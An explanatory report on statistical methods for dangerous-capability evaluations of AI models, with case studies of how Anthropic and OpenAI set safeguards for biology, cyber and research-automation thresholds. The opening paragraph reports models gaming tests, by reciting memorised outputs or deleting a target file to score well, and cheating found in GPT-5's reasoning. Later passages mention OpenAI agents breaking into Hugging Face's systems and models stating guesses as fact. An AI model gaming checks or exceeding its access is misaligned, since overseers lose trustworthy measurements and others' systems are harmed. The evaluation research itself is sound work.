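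Some apparent successes don't show the ability at all. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* describes a hacking exercise in which a model had to extract hidden text from a file. The model never opened the file, but wrote a command and its expected output, including the correct text. The exercise had been in its training data. In another case, a model had to produce output identical to a file's contents. It deleted the file, produced nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. When METR tested GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

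A model may use the same shortcut every time, so 12 successes out of 12 could come from a flaw in the test as easily as from a reliable ability. To tell which, testers have to read the record of what the model did. In the Zero Energy runs, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which would be hard to explain by guessing or memory. Testers can also change details of the task that shouldn't matter to a model with the ability. If the model then starts to fail, it had probably learned the answer to one particular test.

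## What developers did when results were unclear

Models A and B are made up, so their true scores are known. Anthropic did not know Claude Opus 4's true score when it released the model in May 2025, and OpenAI did not know Astra's in August 2026. Both companies applied stronger safeguards while they were still unsure. OpenAI settled its question in less than four weeks, but Anthropic's was still open the following year.

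### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was worried that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological weapons, which was the threshold for its ASL-3 safeguards. In one test, described in the model's system card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

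| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis of the threat had put the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8, and significant additional risk at 5 or more. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below that limit, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still decided that the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the danger threshold.

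The arithmetic supports that decision. The system card doesn't define its ± figures, but 2.8 falls within the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio under either of two readings. If the figures are standard deviations among participants, and each group had nine people, the interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% intervals for the averages, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both calculations take the standard error of the logarithm of a ratio to be roughly √((s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)²), where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors.

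Most of this uncertainty comes from the internet-only group, because its score is low and is the denominator, so a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been about 2.9, and the model would have crossed the threshold with no change in its own performance.

On the first reading of the ± figures, the interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, so the same trial could clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4. Anthropic reached the same conclusion and released Sonnet 4 with its baseline safeguards. (The trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the one it released.)

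Other tests gave mixed results. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the threshold, a score above 80% would indicate that the model had reached it, and anything in between would require more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. The 83% was the highest of five attempts, and luck tends to push the highest score above a model's average. Deloitte's experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

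Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* called this the first real test of the company's policy. Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic described the decision as precautionary and wrote that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

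The test results were only part of the reason. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model these safeguards even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them, and to start finding their faults. Anthropic might therefore have released the model with the same safeguards even if the trial score had been lower.

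In June 2025, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like these show that a model can help an amateur develop a biological weapon. Anthropic had its own doubts about this, since writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* still described the safeguards on Opus 4 as a precaution. It also reported that Claude made no visible difference in a 2024 pilot study, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet.

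That pilot was unlikely to find a statistically significant difference. Suppose four people had the model and four didn't, and each either succeeded or failed. The result would be significant only if everyone in one group succeeded and everyone in the other failed. Even if the model raised the success rate from 25% to 75%, that would happen only about 10% of the time. The internet-only participants also did surprisingly well, which left the model little room for improvement. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion from the pilot and helped pay for a larger laboratory study.

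### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it explained why more testing had not settled how risky its models were. The models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

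A late result is more useful for confirming a danger than for ruling one out. If a trial shows that last year's model gives novices substantial help, this year's better model probably does too. If the trial shows no effect, it may rule out the danger for last year's model, but it is weak evidence about the one people now use. So even a well-run trial may never give a developer grounds to remove safeguards from its newest model.

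The ambiguity also made one of the policy's original aims harder to achieve. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It could apply safeguards to its own models while it was unsure, and it reported that the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. But it found that it had a weak case for asking others to do the same while it was uncertain. It warned that safeguards for more dangerous abilities may be too expensive or difficult for one company to apply alone.

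Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and continued to improve them. Its accounts from September 2025 and February 2026 contain no final finding on whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

By June 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain them. It reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop one. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 against both thresholds. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with additional safeguards for general release.

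Anthropic writes in the system card for the two models that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. On the two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 77% and 91%, against a threshold of 80%. Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally weaker model, had scored 81% on the first task. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's answers and found that they were shorter and often left out small steps that the grading scheme rewarded, so it concluded that the lower score didn't reflect a real loss of ability. The company used its discretion to discount a reassuring score, which made it more cautious.

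Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and applied the ASL-3 safeguards. This was its default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, partly because the model performed well compared with earlier models for which Anthropic had been unable to rule out CB-1.

Deciding whether the model had reached CB-2 was harder. The strongest evidence that it had came from an exercise with six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic saw this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

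Six teams are too few to show clearly whether the specialists' advantage disappeared when everyone had Mythos 5's help. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model, generalist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time. If each specialist team still had a two-in-three chance of beating each generalist team, that would happen about 8% of the time in a simple model of rankings. The result is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if the advantage had disappeared as it is if a substantial one remained. Because all six teams used Mythos 5, the exercise also doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

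In a separate trial, however, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Experts found that the model rarely had original ideas and often went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but close to it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

Anthropic added safeguards for CB-2 anyway. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect advanced biological research and pass the request to a less capable Claude model, while vetted researchers can apply to use Mythos 5's full abilities in biology. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections for both thresholds despite reaching different conclusions about them. The response to CB-2 was narrower than a full restriction on the model, but it still hindered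 legitimate users. Anthropic put broad coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more accurate later.

In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities. In September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had them too and, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5.

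An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2 but finds the evidence limited. The decision relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review estimates that in one automated test, Anthropic gave human competitors between two and ten times the resources it gave the model, which could have biased the model's score downward. It also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any independent assessment of these risks.

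### OpenAI's biology rating

OpenAI has also taken precautions in biology without settling whether they are necessary. According to its August 2026 account, it set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts as its models approached the High threshold. More than a year later, it still described its High rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology as precautionary. It based the rating on four tests of laboratory knowledge.

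| Test | Questions | Score line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is a deliberately high estimate. Astra's safety training makes it refuse some questions, so OpenAI counts those refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge.

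On the hands-on test, whether Astra crosses the line depends on how the tester counts refusals. Its scores imply that it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. It scores 63%, well below the line, if refusals count as failures, and 90% if they count as successes. If the tester leaves them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, Astra scores 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The standard error is then about 5 points, so Astra is only slightly more than one standard error above the line.

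Luck doesn't plausibly explain the virology result, because Astra's score is about nine standard errors above that line even without counting refusals as successes. It is unclear whether people who can get good answers to such questions could do the laboratory work, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't resolve that.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the thresholds on three of the four tests, although it suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be useful. It kept its High safeguards for biology and wrote that laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion".

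### Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI got a clearer answer in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, but it gave no scores. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the doubt came from short tests, leaked answers or disagreement about what Critical means.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and let other work continue. The new requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began to monitor Astra whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and testing.

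The uncertain result was only one cause of the delay. OpenAI said it had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer, until new security rules were in place, and restarted the main one on 28 August. This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from doubt about Astra's abilities.

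The additional tests began with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. But in one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it remembered from its training data. OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the score.

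To check whether Astra was relying on memory, OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra was still far more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but they were enough to show that memory didn't explain the whole result. Finding and using the two unknown flaws was also direct evidence of the ability that OpenAI was looking for.

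OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the harder task of finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system, and building working attacks with them. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to try again on the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

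OpenAI based its decision on all this evidence and didn't single out any one test. The experts' assessments were probably the most important, because the definition of Critical is about unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and ExploitBench mainly tests known ones. The repeat on the official browser also mattered, because if Astra had failed there, the first success would have shown much less about real targets.

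The wording of the threshold left some doubt. A model has to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" to be Critical by this route, and people could agree on the test results but disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". Irregular's testers saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts did see successful attacks on targets they considered hardened.

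OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protection against misuse and monitoring for harmful actions by the model itself. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

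These restrictions make a large difference to defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration of an attack under the default settings, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. If the Critical rating had been a false alarm, defenders without access would have lost this help needlessly. The later evidence and AISI's Zero Energy test in December both supported the first suspicion.

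### A survey that rechecked only the worrying answers

The closest any developer in these cases came to explaining away a crossing was in early 2026, when Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Anthropic had automated tests meant to show that a model was well below the threshold, but many of them could no longer show this for Opus 4.6. On one test, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup when the line was 100-fold, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post.

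Crossing such a threshold shows only that the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, so Anthropic needed other evidence. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 did not choose "Unlikely", the most reassuring answer.

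Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five did not directly answer the question in the follow-up.

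METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but pointed out that following up only on worrying answers could bias the result. Nobody asked the other 11 employees whether they had misunderstood the question, so the follow-up could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it, just like rechecking only the results that cross a threshold.

The survey had other weaknesses. "Unlikely" meant any chance below 50%, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked completely reassuring. Employees also read in the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

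Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. This later evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion but not how the company reached it. Anthropic did not add safeguards for this threshold.

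When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it no longer relied on the automated research tests, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It looked instead at the overall pace of its research and at the model's mistakes in everyday work. In a sample of 886 uses, for example, it found 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, and METR's outside testing supported this conclusion.

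### The missing reversals

In these cases, no developer reported lifting safeguards because a retest showed that a model was below the threshold. Later tests clearly confirmed only one suspicion, Astra's cyber rating. In biology, both companies kept their precautions without proving that the models needed them.

Public cases do not show that false alarms are rare, because they are a selected sample. A company that doubts a high score, tests again and clears the model before release may see no reason to announce it, whereas stronger safeguards affect customers and are hard to introduce quietly. Retests that could show a false alarm are also scarce. The new set of 20 flaws for Astra came closest to repeating a test with fresh tasks, but OpenAI built it because it was worried about leaked answers rather than chance results.

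## What repeated testing and power rules would change

A developer who suspects that a model crossed a danger threshold by luck can build a second set of similar tasks and test the model again. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines the two scores, and the most obvious methods are not the best.

### Combining two scores

Suppose the developer in the example has a second, independent set of 100 tasks with the same 60% score line. On each set, model A (true score 55%, tolerable) has a 16% chance of crossing the line, and model B (true score 65%, dangerous) has a 15% chance of falling short of it.

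The developer could treat a model as dangerous only if it crosses the threshold on both sets. A would then cause a false alarm 2.5% of the time (0.157 × 0.157). But B crosses twice only 73% of the time (0.853 × 0.853), so the developer would miss it 27% of the time. If one crossing is enough, A causes a false alarm 29% of the time, and the developer misses B only about 2% of the time.

Another option is to pool the results, as if the model had taken one test of 200 tasks. This lowers the standard error from about 5 points to 3.5 and cuts both error rates by about half.

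| Rule | Chance of a false alarm for A | Chance of missing B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test of 100 tasks | 16% | 15% |
| Two tests, both must cross | 2.5% | 27% |
| Two tests, either crossing counts | 29% | 2% |
| 200 tasks pooled | 8% | 7% |

Counting how many scores cross the threshold discards information about how far each score is from it. If both scores must cross to trigger safeguards, a model that scores 59% and 75% is cleared despite averaging 67%. If one crossing is enough, a model that scores 61% and 45% gets safeguards despite averaging 53%.

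A developer who cares more about avoiding one kind of error does better by pooling the tasks and moving the line. With a line of about 62% on the pooled score, A sets off false alarms as rarely as when both tests must cross the line, but the developer misses B 18% of the time instead of 27%. With a line of about 57%, false alarms are as common as when crossing on either test is enough, and the developer misses B less than 1% of the time.

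All of these rules require twice as many tasks, and the developer has to keep the second set away from anyone who trains or prompts the model. Repeating the old tasks would take less work, but the result would still depend on chance in which tasks were selected.

### Retesting on one side of the line

Developers may prefer to retest a model only when it crosses the threshold, and to add safeguards only if it crosses again. This is the same as requiring the model to cross on both tests, though it looks more careful. The developer misses B if it falls short on either test, which again happens 27% of the time.

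Pooling the two scores after a crossing reduces this problem. A's false alarm rate is then about 5%, and the developer misses B about 17% of the time. That miss rate is still higher than the original 15% because a retest done only after a crossing can remove a warning but can't add one. Any rule of this form therefore makes release more likely, whatever the developer intends.

A fairer rule is to retest whenever the first score is within 5 points of the line in either direction, and then base the decision on the pooled score. The error rates are about 8% and 7%, almost the same as for pooling every time. The developer needs the second test for slightly less than half of models like A and B. But the rule would sometimes delay a release after a reassuring result, because a model that scored 57% would have to wait for the second test.

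### Many tests and many versions

The more tests a developer runs, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a tolerable model has a 5% chance of crossing the danger threshold on each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of crossing on at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Each test may then cause a false alarm only 0.5% of the time, which keeps the overall rate just under 5%. If A's level is the tolerable one, the score line on a 100-task test rises from about 63% to about 68%, and the chance of catching a model like B on any one test falls from about 65% to 28%.

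That is a serious drawback if the ten tests cover ten different dangers. Running more tests causes more false alarms, but it doesn't make any one danger easier to miss. If a model is dangerous only in cybersecurity, nine tests of other abilities don't change the chance that the cyber test misses it. Instead of raising every line, a developer could retest the close results on fresh tasks.

Testing a series of versions of the same model creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests five versions, each on a fresh set of 100 tasks, and the changes between them don't affect the ability being tested. There is a 57% chance that at least one version crosses the line if all five are like A, and a 55% chance that at least one falls short if all five are like B. A developer who releases the first version to score below the line could release a dangerous model just by continuing to make small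 changes. Reusing the same tasks would make the five results agree more often, but if those tasks happened to be hard for B, every version would be more likely to score below the line.

To prevent this, a developer would have to record every test of every version. If several scores crossed the danger threshold, the developer would also have to give a later score below it little weight, unless it could show that something had lowered the model's ability, for example by testing the earlier and later versions on the same new tasks.

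Testing successive models also helps, because a developer who misses a dangerous model may catch its more capable successor. If B's successor has a true score of 70%, a single test of 100 tasks misses it only about 1.5% of the time. Even if two tests must both cross the threshold, the developer misses it only about 3% of the time. The error then lasts for one generation of models, though B is in use in the meantime.

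Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model such delays mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They rank dangers on a scale from 0 to 10, put the danger threshold at 5, and assume that AI systems move up one unit at each step of progress. In one comparison, the more sensitive set of tests detects the crossing half a step late on average, while a set a quarter as sensitive detects it one and a half steps late.

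The weaker tests still do fairly well as long as the developer keeps building tests for more severe dangers. They miss the crossing altogether slightly less than 10% of the time. If testing becomes sparser just past the threshold, at level 6, that figure rises to 40%, compared with about 10% for the more sensitive tests. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they assume that tests never give false alarms, so their model shows the benefit of sensitive tests but not the drawback. It still suggests that developers should put some of their effort into tests harder than the threshold requires, because these give them another chance to catch a model that an earlier test missed.

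### Planning for power

Instead of repairing a short test with retests, a developer can work out in advance how long it needs to be. If a model's true score is d away from the score line, the number of independent tasks needed is approximately

n = z² × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the true score and z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the acceptable error rate (1.645 for 5%, and 2.33 for 1%). For A, this gives 1.645² × 0.55 × 0.45/0.05², or about 270 tasks. B needs slightly fewer, so 270 tasks bring both errors to 5% or less.

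| True scores of the tolerable and dangerous models | Tasks for 5% errors | Tasks for 1% errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 70% | about 70 | about 140 |
| 55% and 65% | about 270 | about 540 |
| 57.5% and 62.5% | about 1,060 | about 2,120 |

The arithmetic is easy, but the developer first has to write down which true score would be tolerable, which would be dangerous, and how often each kind of mistake is acceptable. Capability thresholds written in words don't specify these numbers. If a developer can't say what score a dangerous model would get, they can't calculate how many tasks the test needs.

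A power rule would also require the developer to disclose the limits of a short test. With 20 tasks and a line at 60%, both error rates are around 5% only if the tolerable model's true success rate is about 42% and the dangerous one's is about 78%. Between those levels, the result depends largely on luck. If tasks come in groups, such as several questions about one procedure, the developer needs more tasks than the table shows.

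### Showing that a model is below the line

On a 100-task test, a rule-out standard clears a model only if it scores about 52% or lower. The test would clear a model with a true score of 40% about 99% of the time and one with a true score of 45% about 92% of the time, but it would clear A only 27% of the time. Clearing A 80% of the time would take about 600 tasks, and clearing it 95% of the time would take about 1,060. A rule-out standard therefore rarely holds back models far below the line. It mainly affects tolerable models close to the line, which would need either a much longer test or unnecessary safeguards.

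Drug regulators use a related method, the non-inferiority trial, to test whether a new drug is no more than a set amount worse than an existing one. A developer could similarly try to show that a new model scores at most a few points higher than a predecessor already judged safe. Giving both models the same tasks cancels some of the luck of task selection. But both scores are noisy, so this needs fewer tasks than a comparison with a fixed threshold only if the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks (a correlation above about 0.5).

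A weakness of the method is that a finding of non-inferiority may mean either that both drugs worked or that neither did, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guide for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Two AI models may likewise get similar scores because neither is dangerous, or because weak prompting hid the abilities of both. To show that the test can detect a difference, a developer would need to include tasks on which a more capable model is known to do better.

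### Margins that match the test

Nobody has a formula for the part of a safety margin that must cover errors such as weak elicitation, but the part that covers luck is easy to calculate. To miss a model like B no more than 5% of the time, the developer should put the line 1.645 standard errors below B's true score of 65%.

| Tasks | Margin below 65% | Score line | Chance of a false alarm for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
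| 25 | 15.7 points | 49.3% | 72% |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 57.2% | 33% |
| 270 | 4.8 points | 60.2% | 4% |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 61.1% | 1% |

With a fixed 5-point margin, a developer who shortens the test is more likely to miss B, perhaps without noticing. If the margin depends on the standard error, that risk stays the same, and a shorter test causes more false alarms instead. A company that wants to avoid false alarms then has a reason to build longer tests.

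People who check manufactured products call this margin a guard band. The standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012), a guide to allowing for measurement uncertainty when deciding whether a product meets its specification. ISO/IEC (2012), which published the same guide as an international standard, explains that the acceptance limit can balance the consumer's risk, that a faulty item passes, against the producer's risk, that a good one fails. In tests for dangerous AI models, the consumer's risk is a miss and the producer's risk is a false alarm, although the "consumer" includes everyone the model could harm.

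UKAS, Britain's accreditation service for laboratories, gives worked examples in *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023). In several, the laboratory passes an item only if the probability of wrongly accepting it is no higher than a stated maximum. An AI developer could use the same kind of rule by publishing the maximum probability of wrong acceptance and calculating the cutoff score from it.

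A guard band can also protect the producer. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a summary of a laboratory leaflet, gives an example where the legal limit for a substance is 2 nanograms per gram. The inspector must be 95% sure that a sample exceeds the legal limit before rejecting it, so the acceptance limit is 3.6. A sample that measures 3.3 therefore passes, even though its most likely value is well over the legal limit. Assuming a different distribution of measurement errors would lower the acceptance limit to about 3.2, and the same sample would fail.

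A promise to include an "appropriate" margin therefore means little unless the developer states which error the margin limits and how it calculated the uncertainty. For example, if the developer treats grouped tasks as independent, the standard error and the margin will both be too small.

### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

All these calculations assume that the grader is right. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit when an AI judge grades most of the answers and sometimes makes mistakes. The test starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe and certifies it only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption, as under a rule-out standard.

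People first label a small set of answers. The developer compares the judge's labels with theirs to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it wrongly flags. If the limit on the true failure rate is α, a model exactly at the limit should get a judged failure rate of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. A model at the limit would have a judged failure rate of 90% × 25% + 10% × 75%, or 30%. The judge grades 10,000 answers from the new model. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, it could certify the model at any judged rate below about 29.2%.

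But the developer has only estimated those error rates. If it used 100 human labels, 25 of which marked failures, the uncertainty in the estimates lowers the cutoff to about 25%. That corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%, so a model has to be well below the limit to pass. More answers from the judge would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. Having to estimate the judge's errors reduces the test's power, and Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap".

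If the developer ignored the judge and used only the 100 human labels, the model would have to fail on fewer than about 18% of them. Using the judge therefore helps only slightly in this example, and using a less accurate one would be worse than using none. Feng and colleagues derived the exact condition under which the judge helps, and confirmed the general pattern on two sets of online comments and a set of chatbot answers. In most of their experiments, an existing method that combines human and AI labels had more power than theirs, but it tells the developer less about the judge's errors.

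Developers would have to pay experts to label a sample for every test that an AI model grades. They would also need separate data to choose the judge, because picking the one that looks best on the calibration labels makes its error rates look too low. The method relies on the bell-curve approximation, so it may be inaccurate when there are very few labels or failures are rare. Tests of dangerous abilities often have both problems, since experts are expensive and a model may succeed only once in many attempts.

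### Stopping a test early

A developer under time pressure may want to check the results partway through and stop if they seem clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the error rate. Suppose the developer checks B's score after 50 of the 100 tasks, and releases B if its score is below the line at that point or at the end. The chance of missing B rises from 15% to about 28%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that somebody who checks an ordinary significance test after every result and keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is no real effect.

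Statisticians have designed tests that allow for this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, describes the evidence in such a test as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a claim, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. In the example, the gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the model is as capable as B. The developer multiplies the gambler's money by 0.45/0.35 (about 1.29) each time the model fails a task and by 0.55/0.65 (about 0.85) each time it solves one. If the model's true score is 65%, the gambler breaks even on average.

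In a fair game, a gambler's chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore clear the model as soon as the money reaches $20, and will wrongly clear B at most 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, if the money falls to 5 cents, the developer can conclude that the model isn't like A, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. For models like A and B, this test takes about 130 tasks on average, around half the 270 in the fixed test with similar error rates.

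The number of tasks saved depends on the model's true score. If that score is exactly 60%, the test takes about 210 tasks on average and can take far more than 270. The developer would therefore need to set a maximum number of tasks in advance and decide what happens if the test reaches it. Under a rule-out standard, a model whose test reached the maximum would get the safeguards.

Other early-stopping rules require less knowledge of how tolerable and dangerous models score, but may take longer. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval that is valid at every stage of the test, and stops when the whole interval is on one side of the limit. By its formula, the interval after 100 tasks is about ±17 points, compared with about ±10 for an ordinary 95% interval. Clearing A would take more than 1,200 tasks if its measured score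 were exactly 55%. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start with an ordinary test of a planned length. At each step, they calculate how likely the full test is to give a significant result, and stop when that probability is high enough.

Zhou and colleagues go further and let auditors choose when to stop and which cases to try next. They report reaching sound conclusions with as few as 20 observations in some experiments, which mostly shows how quickly a well-aimed search can expose a serious weakness. If a model passes such an audit, we know only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a problem. Passing is evidence about the model as a whole only if the auditor would have found a problem that was there. Similarly, failing to elicit a dangerous ability is evidence that the model lacks it only if the testers would have elicited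 it had it been there.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Error rates apply only if the developer would have analyzed the data the same way whatever the results. The developer therefore needs to write down the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the grader and the threshold before anyone sees a score. The developer should also record in advance how refusals will be counted, because that choice alone can move a model across the threshold, as it could have for GPT-6 Astra on the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge.

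Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* offers one simple format. Testers run each task several times and group the tasks by difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate drops to a figure the testers chose in advance, such as 10%. They still need a plan for chance variation, because a few lucky successes on hard tasks could move the model up a level.

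Bova and colleagues suggest that testers also record the results they would expect if their current estimate of the danger is right, and if it is too low. This would make it harder to dismiss a surprising score later. They say developers facing a tight deadline may treat an early warning as a false positive and then put their remaining effort into justifying that decision.

A plan can allow other analyses. If testers discover halfway through that a tool is broken, they should fix it and report the results from before and after the fix. Publishing the plan could reveal the tasks to people who train models, but the developer could give a dated copy to an outside evaluator and publish the plan after the release.

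### The two-trial rule for drugs

The best-known rule requiring a repeated result comes from drug approval. Since 1962, US law has required manufacturers to show that a drug works, and the FDA generally took this to mean at least two sound trials, each convincing on its own. The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) explains that an ineffective drug has a one in 40 chance of a favorable result in a conventional trial. Companies run hundreds of trials a year, so some ineffective drugs are bound to succeed by luck. Requiring success in two trials reduces each ineffective drug's chance to about one in 1,600.

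The FDA also warned companies against presenting only their best result. One successful trial would not be persuasive if several similar trials had failed, unless the company had a strong reason to discount the failures. The same objection would apply to an AI developer that tests version after version until one scores below the danger threshold.

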